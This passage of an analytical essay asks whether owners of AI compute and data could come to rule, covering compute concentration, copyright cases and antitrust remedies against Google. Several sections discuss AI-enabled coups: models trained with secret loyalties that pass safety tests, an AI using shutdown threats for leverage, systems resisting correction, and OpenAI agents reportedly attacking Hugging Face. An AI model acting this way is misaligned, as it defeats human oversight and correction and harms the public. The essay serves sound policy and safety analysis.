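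In a comment on the forum post where Kulveit (2025) shared the paper, Matthew Barnett suggests that a peaceful loss of power could be good. Industrialisation weakened the aristocracy, and few people regret that. But the aristocracy lost power to other humans, and its descendants kept a share of it as voters and workers. The example also weakens the hope that owning shares in AI companies would protect people, since aristocrats owned a great deal and still lost their dominance. Barnett may be right that a world run by machines could be good, but humanity would still have a master.

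A reader of the LessWrong post on *Gradual Disempowerment* fairly asked for more concrete scenarios and more evidence. The paper's strongest historical evidence is its comparison with oil states, but there are exceptions. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can outlast a government's need for its citizens' money. However, Norway still needs its citizens to run its ministries and serve in its army, so its example doesn't show what would happen if a state didn't need people at all.

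### Servants who think they are in charge

In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, an extract from his 2026 book, the biophysicist Gregory Stock argues that a superintelligence would not need to enslave people. He imagines that even an AI that wasn't very bright would want people to build power stations and chip factories, dig up rare minerals, carry phones that monitor them and put weapons under its control. He points out that people already do all of these things. To avoid a rebellion, the AI would let them believe that it was all their own idea.

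This is a good answer to anyone who expects enslavement to look like a robot army. But it doesn't show that people are servants, because the ordinary wish to make money or get useful tools would also explain why they build data centres. People can work to help something grow without obeying it, as gardeners do with roses. They are also free to stop, and investors who lost faith in AI could cancel next year's data centres.

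Stock doesn't believe in doomsday scenarios, but he describes how an AI could get rid of humanity if it wanted to. It would wait a hundred years while people connected it to their transport, factories, homes and electricity, and then switch itself off. This would be like the technicians' strike, except that the AI would be the one to stop working. If people couldn't live without the system, its threat to stop working could be enough to make them obey, without any weapons.

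### When reliance becomes rule

People rely on surgeons and pilots without being ruled by them, so relying on a superintelligence wouldn't by itself make it humanity's master. Sharma and colleagues similarly write that deferring to someone isn't harmful in itself and that losing a skill needn't be either. For example, a sailor who navigates by satellite and has forgotten how to use the stars hasn't lost anything they care about.

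That is reasonable as long as the satellites work and somebody else can still navigate by the stars. Whether people can take a decision back depends partly on whether they still have the skills to make it. Suppose that after ten years of approving the machine's answers, the hospital's doctors are right only 70 per cent of the time. Switching the machine off would now reduce accuracy by 25 percentage points instead of 10. The machine would also be right in 89 per cent of disagreements, up from 77, even though it had not improved. As deferring weakened their skills, the doctors would have more reason each year to keep doing it.

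People also need a way to challenge individual decisions. A patient who is refused an operation needs to know why and to reach someone who can judge the case independently and change the decision. A doctor who reviews the appeal by asking the same machine will probably get the same answer, and a different machine trained on the same records may repeat the mistake. Kulveit and colleagues expect this problem to spread to government, where decisions could become so complex that people would need more AI to review them.

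Neither Diella nor Claude comes close to ruling anyone by this standard. Albanians can challenge Diella in court, and most of Claude's users could manage without it, though a few told it that they couldn't. A harder case would be a system that had run a country's taxes, pensions and hospitals for twenty years. Parliament might keep the legal right to switch it off, but would be very unlikely to do so if that would stop pensions for months and nobody remembered how to calculate them. The company that maintained the system could still change how it worked, so the company would hold much of the power that parliament had lost.

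## Who holds the data and compute, and whether they would be the real masters

A company that ran a country's pensions with AI might rent its computers from a second company, which bought the chips from a third, which paid a fourth to manufacture them. Each of these companies would have some power over the system, so "who controls AI?" has different answers for chips, data centres, models and user data.

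### Chips and data centres

Chipmaking is probably the most concentrated part. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that Nvidia accounts for over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, and that one Taiwanese company makes most of the chips in AI data centres. Nvidia's four or five largest customers have provided about half of its data-centre revenue since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

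Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. It puts Google's share alone at about a quarter, equal in computing power to around five million Nvidia H100 chips. Most of Google's compute comes from chips it designs itself, though it relies on other companies to supply them.

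Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent, but China's share is larger by other measures. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* derives a share of about 11 per cent from the same data by counting electricity instead of calculations. The share is presumably higher because the chips that Chinese companies can get do fewer calculations per watt. Epoch AI, which grouped large chip clusters by location rather than owner, put China's share of their performance at 15 per cent in May 2025 and the American share at about three-quarters.

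The 5 per cent leaves out smuggled chips and any compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. One estimate puts the number of advanced Nvidia chips smuggled into China in 2024 at over 100,000, which is only about half a per cent of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Chinese factories won't close the gap soon either. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* forecasts that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

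A government with a small share of the world's compute can still use AI to rule its own people, since recognising faces in a crowd takes far less computing power than training a frontier model. But its small share makes it harder for that government to overtake everyone else.

So few companies own so much computing power mainly because it is expensive. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s and cost about $35 billion. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported that the four companies planned to spend 77 per cent more on buildings and equipment than in 2025. Few others can borrow on that scale or reserve scarce chips and electricity years ahead.

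This spending also makes the owners less independent. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by the five big owners would overtake the cash from their normal operations in the third quarter of 2026. To keep building after that, they would need savings or money from lenders and investors, who can change their minds.

### The laboratories

The companies that own the most compute aren't always the ones that train the best models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much the five leading American laboratories were using in December 2025, in H100 equivalents:

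| Laboratory | Compute in use | 90% interval | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 10% |

(The shares are arithmetic from the middle estimates.)

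No laboratory had even a third of the total, and the intervals for the top two overlap so much that either could have been first. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute. Anthropic gets most of its compute from Amazon and Google, and Google is also a direct competitor. SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. A supplier could in principle shut down a rival by cutting off its compute, though it would lose a very large customer and probably face a lawsuit.

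Together the five used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents, which was 31 per cent of all the AI compute sold by then, or 38 per cent of the 16 million that Epoch AI guesses were already running. Much of the rest served other cloud customers or, at Google and Meta, the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* says these systems are probably very lucrative and that large models now run many of them. Counting only chatbots would therefore miss a lot of the AI that already influences people.

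Training favours large companies because it costs the same however many people use the result. Epoch AI's figures imply that OpenAI spent around $17 billion on compute in 2025, with about half going to research and training. Spread over its roughly one billion users, that half comes to about $8 each. A rival that spent as much on research but had 50 million users would have to recover $160 from each of them. (In practice, businesses pay much more than ordinary users, and some users pay nothing.)

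*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes how this advantage can build on itself. Compute makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and the customers' money pays for more compute. OpenAI's growth fits this account. The electrical capacity of the computers it uses roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

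### Whether user data keeps the leader ahead

Another loop would be harder for a rival to break, because the rival can't easily buy its way in. People use a product, their use generates data, the company uses the data to improve the product, and the better product attracts more people. Marciniak lists this loop as one source of concentration but doesn't test how strong it is.

The strength of this feedback loop depends on how much the data improves the product and how many people the improvement attracts. Suppose a company gains 10 per cent more users, and their data improves the product enough to attract another 3 per cent. If each later round is also three-tenths the size of the one before, the gain levels off at about 14 per cent (10/(1 − 0.3)), which helps the company but doesn't give it the whole market. For the gain to keep growing without levelling off, each round would have to be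 at least as large as the last.

The evidence on returns to data counts against a runaway lead for whoever has the most. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, doubling the amount of text removes 22 per cent of the loss that comes from having too little of it (1 − 2^−0.3658). Doubling it again removes 22 per cent of what remains. That law describes pretraining text, not records of how people use a chatbot, but simple statistics suggest a similar pattern for users' ratings. If a company asks users which of two answers they prefer, 10,000 ratings give a typical error of half a percentage point and a million give 0.05. The larger sample is more precise, but either is enough to show which answer users prefer unless the two are almost equally popular.

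In persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 56,000 conversations were enough to make a small model roughly 50% more persuasive. A company whose chatbot has 100 million conversations a day would collect that many in under a minute, and a much smaller company could do so within a day.

Having more users helps most with rare problems. If a software fault comes up once in ten million conversations, the large company sees it ten times a day, while a rival with a million conversations a day sees it once every ten days. The leader would learn faster about such faults, as well as unusual illnesses and new types of fraud, and its users might notice.

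Results so far don't suggest that the largest collection of personal data produces the best general model. Google and Meta have records of billions of people's searches, messages and contacts. Yet in September 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* listed two OpenAI models, with scores of 166 and 162, and one Anthropic model, with 164, at the top of its capabilities index. Personal records may be much more valuable for advertising, or for an assistant that manages someone's daily life, than for training a general model.

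Customers who find it hard to leave also give a company power, even if their data no longer improves its models. Someone who has spent five years telling an assistant about their family, work and health would have to start again with a new one. Marciniak describes the same problem for businesses, which adapt their files, security and staff training to one supplier.

### Rivals, open models and falling prices

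A company that abuses its position can lose customers to other laboratories, and no company can withdraw an open-weight model once it has been released. Epoch AI found in October that the best open-weight model at hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six or seven months earlier. The cost of getting a fixed level of performance from a language model has also fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level.

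The lead in building AI data centres has also changed hands. In Epoch AI's record of the largest one, first place passes from Google to SpaceXAI, then to the Amazon site that Anthropic uses, with Microsoft and Meta also holding it at times.

This competition protects customers better than it protects a country. Six months is a short wait for a business that wants cheap translation, but a long time for only one organisation to have a system that can break into well-defended computers. The public also can't see how far ahead a company's internal models are, as METR's work at Anthropic showed.

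Companies with the same model can still have unequal power if one has more compute. A company with a million H100s can run a hundred times as many copies of an open-weight model as one with 10,000. If each copy does the work of an employee, the first company gets a hundred times as much work from the model. Lower prices help both companies without reducing that ratio.

Competing products can also depend on the same suppliers. Marciniak warns that a market may offer many models that all run on one company's chips or in one company's cloud. Google comes closest to owning every layer, with its own chip designs, data centres, laboratory, phone software and search engine. It still relies on factories it doesn't own and needs governments to let it operate.

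Because of that last dependence, none of these companies is a master in the sense used here. Marciniak writes of "private governance", in which a company's terms of service work like laws that customers can't negotiate. He thinks the danger is greatest when people need the service, can't replace the supplier, can't see how it makes decisions and have nowhere to appeal. A company in that position has serious power over its customers, but a parliament can still change the law and the police can still enter the company's offices.

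### How AI could replace a ruler's followers

Anyone who wanted to remove those limits by force would normally need help from many people. A president who cancels an election needs soldiers to occupy parliament, officials to run the ministries and engineers to keep the power on. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers were reluctant to use force against the assembly's members, who got inside and voted within hours to end martial law.

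In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this protection, even in an established democracy. They describe three ways it might happen:

- **Open loyalty.** A head of government or military commander replaces people with AI systems that obey only that leader.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone at an AI company trains its systems to serve them while passing every safety test. Armies and ministries then install the systems without knowing.
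- **Exclusive access.** A few people keep the best systems for themselves and use their skill at planning, hacking, persuasion and weapons design to gain power until nobody can stop them.

A coup plot is much more likely to stay secret if few people are involved. Suppose a coup needs 1,000 people, and each has a 1 per cent chance of warning the authorities. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody talks is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. With ten people it is about 90 per cent. Real soldiers influence one another, so the first figure understates the plotters' chances, but the risk of a leak still explains why plotters usually recruit as few people as they can.

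A thousand copies of one model wouldn't decide independently, so if the model has a 99 per cent chance of obeying an illegal order, it's quite possible that all the copies will obey. This could also protect people, because a model that reliably refused such orders would refuse everywhere at once. Whoever decides how the model responds to illegal orders would have more control over the copies than any general has had over an army of conscripts.

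The argument holds only if machines can do the followers' work. Until robots can guard a prison or repair a power station, a coup leader would still need thousands of people who could refuse. The danger could come earlier in work done entirely on computers, such as monitoring citizens or running a tax office.

### Companies, states and single leaders

A company starts with the best access to the models but has no army, and its data centres are subject to the laws of the countries they stand in. OpenAI and Anthropic also rent data centres from other companies, which could cut them off. The most plausible way around these obstacles is a secret loyalty to the company, trained into AI systems that the government itself would buy and install. But the company's own engineers, outside testers or any later round of training might reveal the loyalty or remove it by accident. These safeguards are less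 reassuring if AI systems do most of the engineering and testing.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Large numbers of employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's main funder and cloud supplier, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. He returned, and most of the board members who had dismissed him left the board. The board had the legal right to dismiss him but couldn't enforce its decision without the staff or the money. If AI agents had been doing the staff's work, the threat to resign would have been much weaker, and whoever held the agents' passwords might have won.

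A government already has soldiers, police and the power to give companies orders. It could take over an AI laboratory or demand exclusive use of its best model in the name of national security. Courts, regional governments and opposition parties could resist, but they rely on people to act. A government could replace the officials who carry out court orders with software that ignores the orders, and elections offer less protection if the winner can prevent the next one.

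Ruling one country is still far from ruling humanity. Other governments have nuclear weapons and would have good reason to act before a rival's lead became overwhelming. The American government has an advantage because most AI compute is on its territory. To turn this into control of the world, it would need a decisive lead, and it would face the same difficulties in getting one as a superintelligence trying to take over by itself. A world divided between several permanent AI dictatorships seems easier to reach than a single world dictatorship, and might not feel very different to the people living in it.

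The single leader could be a president or a company founder. Such a leader would no longer have to share power with generals and party officials, who have overthrown many dictators. But one person can't supervise a state. A ruler who reviewed decisions for ten hours a day, at a minute each, would get through 600. If the machines made a million decisions a day, the ruler would review 0.06 per cent of them and have to trust the machines with the rest.

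The death of the person in control is another problem for this plan. Dictatorships are often at their weakest when the ruler dies, because the survivors can change course. A system that obeyed only one person might go on enforcing that person's last instructions, with nobody left who was entitled to change them. Nobody could then overrule the machine, although its builders had meant it to be a servant.

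### Whether the owners could control a superintelligence

If a superintelligence had goals of its own, its owners would be in roughly the same position as everyone else. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* thinks a coup would make things worse. Plotters have to trust AI to take power for them, and they can't easily use people to check the AI because most people oppose the plot. A misaligned system could therefore easily keep the power it had won.

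The commenter considers how the risk of a human coup affects the risk of a machine takeover. Suppose that without any coup there is a 20 per cent chance that machines take over and an 80 per cent chance that nobody does. If human plotters then succeed in 10 per cent of cases, one might expect both chances to shrink in proportion, to 18 and 72 per cent. The commenter thinks they would be about 20 and 70 per cent instead, because the same conditions help both would-be rulers and misaligned machines. The commenter also allows that if machines seized power and handed it to the plotter, this would be evidence that alignment had worked.

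OpenAI didn't fully control its agents in July, even though no one was plotting a coup. It had every reason to want them contained, but they attacked Hugging Face anyway. OpenAI could at least let METR examine the records afterwards, whereas someone secretly leading a coup couldn't invite outside investigators.

A system built to be loyal to one leader could also be hard for that leader to correct. To be useful in a coup, it must resist correction by courts, auditors and honest engineers. If its training went slightly wrong, the same resistance could stop the leader's own engineers from fixing it. Owners could more safely correct a system that several people can inspect and stop, but it would be much less useful for seizing power.

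The owners of data and compute would have their best chance of becoming the real masters before AI reaches superintelligence, when systems could replace human followers but not outwit their owners. No one knows how long that stage would last, but it might be only months if AI research sped up sharply. A group that took power during it would have to decide whether to stop improving its systems, and rivals elsewhere would give it a reason to continue.

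### How experts rank the danger

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists to rate 24 AI risks over the next five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may revise their answers in later rounds.

Power centralisation ranked fourth for expected severity, averaging 3.47 out of 5. Dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks each scored 3.49, so the order among the four means little. The experts gave power centralisation an 18 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if nobody took new precautions (95 per cent interval 12 to 25), and an 11 per cent chance with practical, affordable precautions. When all the experts named their three greatest worries, 23.5 per cent included power centralisation, second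 only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 per cent.

These numbers don't give the probability of a coup. The category covers unfair distribution of AI's benefits as well as concentrated power, so an expert could have rated it highly while thinking mostly about inequality. A catastrophe could mean over a million deaths, irreversible authoritarian rule, or a financial loss of more than $100 billion. That sum is less than a seventh of what four companies planned to spend on construction and equipment in 2026. Saeri and colleagues warn that the percentages summarise beliefs and aren't calibrated forecasts.

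Experts in the study rated the general public and AI users as the most vulnerable, and the companies that supply compute and data as among the least vulnerable. They assigned most of the responsibility for preventing harm to model developers and governments. One participant called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk" because the companies building AI are often in the best position to benefit from it.

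### O'Sullivan's charge against the warnings

Some critics think talking about superintelligence is itself a way of gaining power. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in Noema, James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, observes that the loudest warnings come from the people building the technology. He thinks these warnings work to their advantage. In his view, a company that warns of extinction makes itself seem indispensable. Adding that a less careful rival might build it first gives the company an excuse to go faster, and claiming a special responsibility helps it avoid public control.

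He argues that the same talk distracts from harm AI is already doing. Amazon's warehouse workers, for example, carry devices that set their routes and record their pace. Hundreds of thousands of people, mostly in poorer countries, view violent and abusive material to train software to filter it. In his view, governments instead apply their strongest rules to hypothetical future systems.

An Amazon warehouse worker who takes instructions from software and can't question it already lives with a small version of rule by machine. But the software isn't the master, because Amazon wrote the rules and can change them. The worker can also resign, though perhaps not easily.

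O'Sullivan's account of government is weaker. One of his main examples is Executive Order 14110, which required developers of very large models to report safety information to the US government. He describes it in the present tense, although President Trump had revoked it in January 2025. If fear of superintelligence had dominated policy as much as he suggests, the order would have been harder to revoke.

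A warning can also be true even if it benefits the person who gives it. Smoking was dangerous even though tobacco companies would have profited from selling a safer cigarette. Turing and Good described machines surpassing people decades before anyone could raise money by saying so. O'Sullivan notes that since the mid-twentieth century, researchers have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades. That is a fair reason to distrust predicted dates, but a weaker reason to treat the systems as imaginary, since 6 per cent of the mathematics preprints that Epoch AI examined for August 2026 credited AI with a substantial research contribution.

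His suspicion is still useful for testing particular proposals. When a chief executive says that AI is dangerous and that his company should therefore build it with little interference, the conclusion is convenient for him. He gives up some control if he instead accepts outsiders with the authority to stop a project. O'Sullivan grants that abstract work on superintelligence clarified questions of control that later helped with practical policy. He also says that the real issue is who decides what kinds of intelligence people build. He agrees on that point with *AI-enabled coups*, which takes superintelligence much more seriously than he does.

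### The danger of giving it to everyone

Spreading the technology widely to avoid concentrated control could also be dangerous, as Grey and Segerie (2025) explain in *The AI Risk Spectrum*. One determined person with AI might do what used to take a team of experts and a lot of money, such as designing a new pathogen. If a billion people had such a system and only one in ten million wanted to cause mass death, a hundred people would be trying.

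Whether attackers would succeed depends on how hard it is to defend against each kind of attack. Software companies can use the same AI to find and repair flaws before criminals exploit them. Epoch AI's surveys from June and September 2026 found no detectable rise in the share of American adults who had suffered a cyber incident since the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, one of that year's strongest models. That is mildly encouraging about everyday crime, but it is weak evidence about rare disasters. It also may not apply to open-weight models, which a company can't restrict or withdraw as it can Claude. A new disease is harder to defend against than a software attack, because doctors have to develop a vaccine and get it to billions of people.

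Wide distribution wouldn't necessarily prevent gradual disempowerment, either, since a thousand companies with equally good AI would compete harder than five. Nobody could rule the others or stop the competition for all of them.

Sharing access to an AI is different from sharing control of it. A billion people can use ChatGPT, but OpenAI decides how to train it and can change it overnight. Control could be spread among several governments, companies and courts without giving everyone an unrestricted model. Anyone seeking to rule would then need people with different interests to agree, much as rulers have needed soldiers and officials. That protection would fail if the few who shared control decided they had more to gain from ruling together.

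## Proposals that change who controls data and compute

The owners of data and compute hold their position partly because of laws and budgets. Copyright law determines whether a company has to pay for the text it trains on. Competition law limits what the company can do to keep rivals out, and public spending determines whether anyone except a company can afford to train a large model. Changing these laws and budgets would mainly weaken the assumption that a few owners control what a superintelligence needs, but it wouldn't change its goals.

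### Copyright rulings and settlements

In the United States, most disputes over training data turn on fair use, a rule that lets people copy protected work without permission in some circumstances. Judges usually give most weight to the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. They call copying "transformative" if it serves a new purpose. Three rulings have come out differently:

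| Case | What the company trained | Was the training fair use? | Do lost licence fees count as harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic, June 2025 | Claude, on books | Yes, though keeping a library of pirated books wasn't | No |
| Kadrey v. Meta, June 2025 | Llama, on books | Yes, on the evidence presented | No |
| Thomson Reuters v. ROSS, September 2026 | A legal search tool, on summaries of points of law | No | Yes |

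ROSS wanted to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. According to Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026), Thomson Reuters refused to sell ROSS a licence, so ROSS bought training material that another company had built from Westlaw's summaries. The appeals court found that ROSS had copied the summaries for much the same purpose as their owner, and could have trained on the court rulings, which are free. The court distinguished ROSS's tool, which only returned existing passages, from models that write new text, so the ruling doesn't decide whether OpenAI or Anthropic may train on books.

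The disagreement over licence fees could affect far more money than ROSS ever had. The judge in the Meta case thought that counting lost fees would be circular when the training is transformative. An author loses a fee only if the law entitled her to one, which is what the court has to decide. Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) suggests that the rulings may be compatible, with lost fees mattering only when the training isn't transformative. The large combined case against OpenAI and Microsoft was still pending in November.

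Anthropic won the dispute over training but still faced a trial over more than 7 million pirated books, with possible damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It settled for $1.5 billion, and a judge gave final approval in July 2026, according to The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*. The settlement pays roughly $3,000 for each of about 482,000 books, Broadband Breakfast's *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026) reports. The judge rejected requests to make Anthropic delete its models, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Piracy Settlement Gets Final Approval* notes that authors can still sue over what Claude writes.

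The settlement binds only Anthropic and the authors and publishers who didn't opt out. It paid them without giving them any say over Claude, and $1.5 billion is about 4 per cent of what the New Carlisle data centre cost. High prices for data could even make AI more concentrated. If every licence cost $3,000, a million books would cost $3 billion, which Google could pay and a university couldn't. (The $3,000 was compensation for piracy, so ordinary licences may cost much less.)

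Companies have also signed licensing deals voluntarily. In 2024, News Corp reportedly agreed to let OpenAI use its journalism for more than $250 million over five years, and Google reportedly agreed to pay the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year. Such deals favour owners of large archives, who aren't always the people who wrote them. Reddit, for example, gets the money for posts its users wrote. The deals may still help smaller publishers in court, because each one is evidence that a market for training data exists. The law firm Baker Botts expects judges to examine closely whether a deal's price was really for training, since many contracts bundle several things.

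### Disclosure in the EU

Authors can't demand payment if they don't know who used their work. Under the EU's AI Act, developers who offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based, must publish a summary of their training data. They must use the European Commission's template to list the main datasets and the web domains that supplied the most text. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can fine developers from August 2026.

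A newspaper could learn from such a summary that a developer had scraped its site. A novelist probably couldn't learn whether a developer had used a particular book, because developers don't have to list individual works. Disclosure makes other rules easier to enforce, including any that require payment, but it doesn't take data away from anyone.

### Bargaining as a group

Even a writer who knows that a company used her work has little bargaining power alone. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) trace this weakness to an old economic problem: information is expensive to produce and almost free to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero. Copyright, secrecy and public funding have partly made up for this. AI weakens that protection because it can extract what is useful from a text without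 reproducing its wording.

Vincent and colleagues expect the benefits to go to whoever has the capital to act on the information. At the extreme, they warn of a "capital singularity", in which wealth, information and market power end up with very few actors or even one. Their remedy resembles a trade union:

1. People who produce information, such as journalists or researchers, form a joint venture that pools their data. They also try to block routes by which AI companies could get it without negotiating.
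2. A trusted organisation negotiates for them. It can ask for payment, regular reports on how a company uses the data, or limits on what the company does with the finished model.
3. Researchers develop ways to estimate how much a set of data improves a model, so that both sides can judge whether an offer is fair.
4. Competition authorities confirm that the arrangement is legal.

Without the last step, members could be prosecuted for the coordination the plan depends on, because competition law generally forbids rivals to fix prices together. Vincent and colleagues want a "safe harbour", a rule protecting these groups from prosecution. They admit that a group could become a harmful cartel. Their scheme is still a proposal, and it would bind only companies that signed an agreement.

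The formulas for training data give a rough idea of a group's bargaining power. Suppose a million people each wrote an equal share of a model's training text. If one of them withdraws, the part of the loss that comes from having too little text rises by about 0.00004 per cent under the corrected Chinchilla law. If half of them withdraw together, it rises by 29 per cent (2^0.3658 ≈ 1.29), which looks like a strong threat.

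But the developer could train on the remaining half twice. This would be worth 98 per cent of the original set by Muennighoff and colleagues' formula for repeated text, and the data term would rise by less than 1 per cent. The developer could therefore withstand a strike by writers of ordinary prose fairly easily. The calculation assumes that the missing half resembles the remaining half, so a group would do better if it held something unavailable elsewhere, such as today's news or detailed records of how surgeons deal with complications.

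A data trust is another way to organise such a group. Its trustees manage people's data and have a legal duty to act in those people's interests. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, explored the idea in 2019 through pilots on the illegal wildlife trade, food waste and services in the London borough of Greenwich. These pilots involved tiny amounts of data compared with what Google or Meta holds. A trust also has to persuade people to join, even though each person's share of any payment may be too small to notice.

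Members might care more about limits on use than about money. A patients' trust could let a company train a model to detect tumours but forbid the company to predict which patients will cost an insurer most. That would weaken the assumption that a system could know individuals well enough to steer them, but only for records the company couldn't get elsewhere. Trustees would also need the right to inspect the company's work, since removing data from a trained model is harder than deleting a file.

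### What Google has to share with its rivals

Courts can order companies to share data that rivals could never have obtained by negotiating. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search. Google had paid Apple, Samsung and others more than $20 billion a year to be the default search engine, according to Business Standard's *Judge denies Google bid to pause search data-sharing order in monopoly case*. Being the default brought in users, whose behaviour helped Google improve its search engine. Mehta called records of what people search for and click on "the bread and butter of Google's scale advantage", as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025) reports.

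The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) took effect in February 2026 and lasts six years. It requires Google to give qualified rivals:

- **A map of the web.** This lists the pages in Google's search index, with the dates when Google first saw and last visited each one, and a score for how likely it is to be spam.
- **Records of users' behaviour.** Google must hand over the American user data behind two of its search models at least twice, after applying privacy safeguards.
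- **Search results.** A rival can use Google's results for up to 40 per cent of its American queries in the first year, and for a falling share over the next four.

Rivals pay only what it costs Google to supply each additional unit of data, but they get search results on ordinary commercial terms. Google can keep its algorithms and finished language models. The judgment also limits deals that make Google's search engine or AI products the default to one year at a time.

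Chatbot makers can qualify as rivals under the order, but they must meet security standards, accept audits, show a plan to compete in search or search advertising, and pose no risk to American national security. *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data*, in The Business Times, reports Google's complaint that OpenAI could be one of the recipients. If so, the order would move some power from one of the largest AI companies to another. It would also help a small search company, but that company would still need chips to train a frontier model.

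Sharing has been slow to start. In May 2026, Mehta refused to suspend the order during the appeal because any sharing was still months away, but he allowed Google to ask again before it began. *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by late October he was worried about how long the preparations were taking. *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* (Koenig, 2026) reports that in November the committee of experts overseeing the order told him that AI companies could receive search results without being able to use them for "grounding". Grounding means basing a model's answers on material retrieved for it, so the restriction would make the results less useful to a chatbot.

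Both sides have appealed and asked for a hearing as early as 9 December (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). Google says it earned its dominance and that sharing data would expose trade secrets it could never recover. The government wants stronger remedies. The states that joined the case argue in a filing that Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (quoted in Dreid, 2026, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*).

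The government had also asked Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He refused, partly because there was ample evidence that Google's lawful strengths, such as the quality of its search results, had helped it keep its monopoly. In September 2026, a second judge, Leonie Brinkema, declined to break up Google's advertising business. She ordered Google to make its advertising tools work with an open industry standard and let publishers export their own data, as Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) explains.

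In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) objects that both judges found Google had broken the law but let it keep the means it had used to break it. He works for the Open Markets Institute, which supported the government in both cases. His criticism has some force because conduct rules need years of supervision, and chatbots may have changed how people search by the time rivals receive the data. Selling Chrome would have needed less supervision, but it would have affected AI only indirectly, since a browser gives its owner users but no chips.

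Competition law could also make AI harder to control. If the leading laboratories agreed to slow down for safety, a court might treat the agreement as a conspiracy among rivals to hold back their products. Legal 500 already reports a new lawsuit over alleged coordination among leading AI developers to slow technological progress. A country that wanted both more competition and an agreed pause would probably need to write an exception into the law.

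### Clouds and partnerships in Europe

European authorities have looked more directly at compute. In July 2025, an inquiry by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found that competition in cloud computing wasn't working well, and recommended considering special rules for Amazon and Microsoft. That November, the European Commission began investigating whether their cloud services should come under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on powerful platforms. The EU's Data Act already requires cloud companies to make it easier for customers to switch providers, and will ban switching charges from January 2027.

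These measures would help customers who are stuck with one supplier. A laboratory such as Anthropic could move its work more easily, which would reduce a cloud company's power over it. But the laboratory would still need another supplier with enough chips, and few companies have a million H100s to spare.

Partnerships are harder to regulate because they often don't count as mergers. The British authority examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and decided in March 2025 that it couldn't review the partnership under merger law, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but hadn't taken control. A cloud company can fund a laboratory, supply its computers and sell its models without buying it. Marciniak therefore argues that authorities should examine the whole network of contracts for chips, cloud services and access to users, not only the market for models.

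### Public computers and open models

Governments can also fund public language models. The best-known example is Apertus, which two Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in September 2025. Its developers published the parameters, the training code and the methods for rebuilding the training data. They also excluded text from websites that had opted out of AI crawling, even if an archive had collected the text before the opt-out.

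Apertus was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, as many as Llama 3, so a shortage of public text isn't the main constraint on such projects. But the larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters, while the largest Llama 3 has 405 billion. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so Meta used nearly six times as much compute, and it released its model more than a year earlier.

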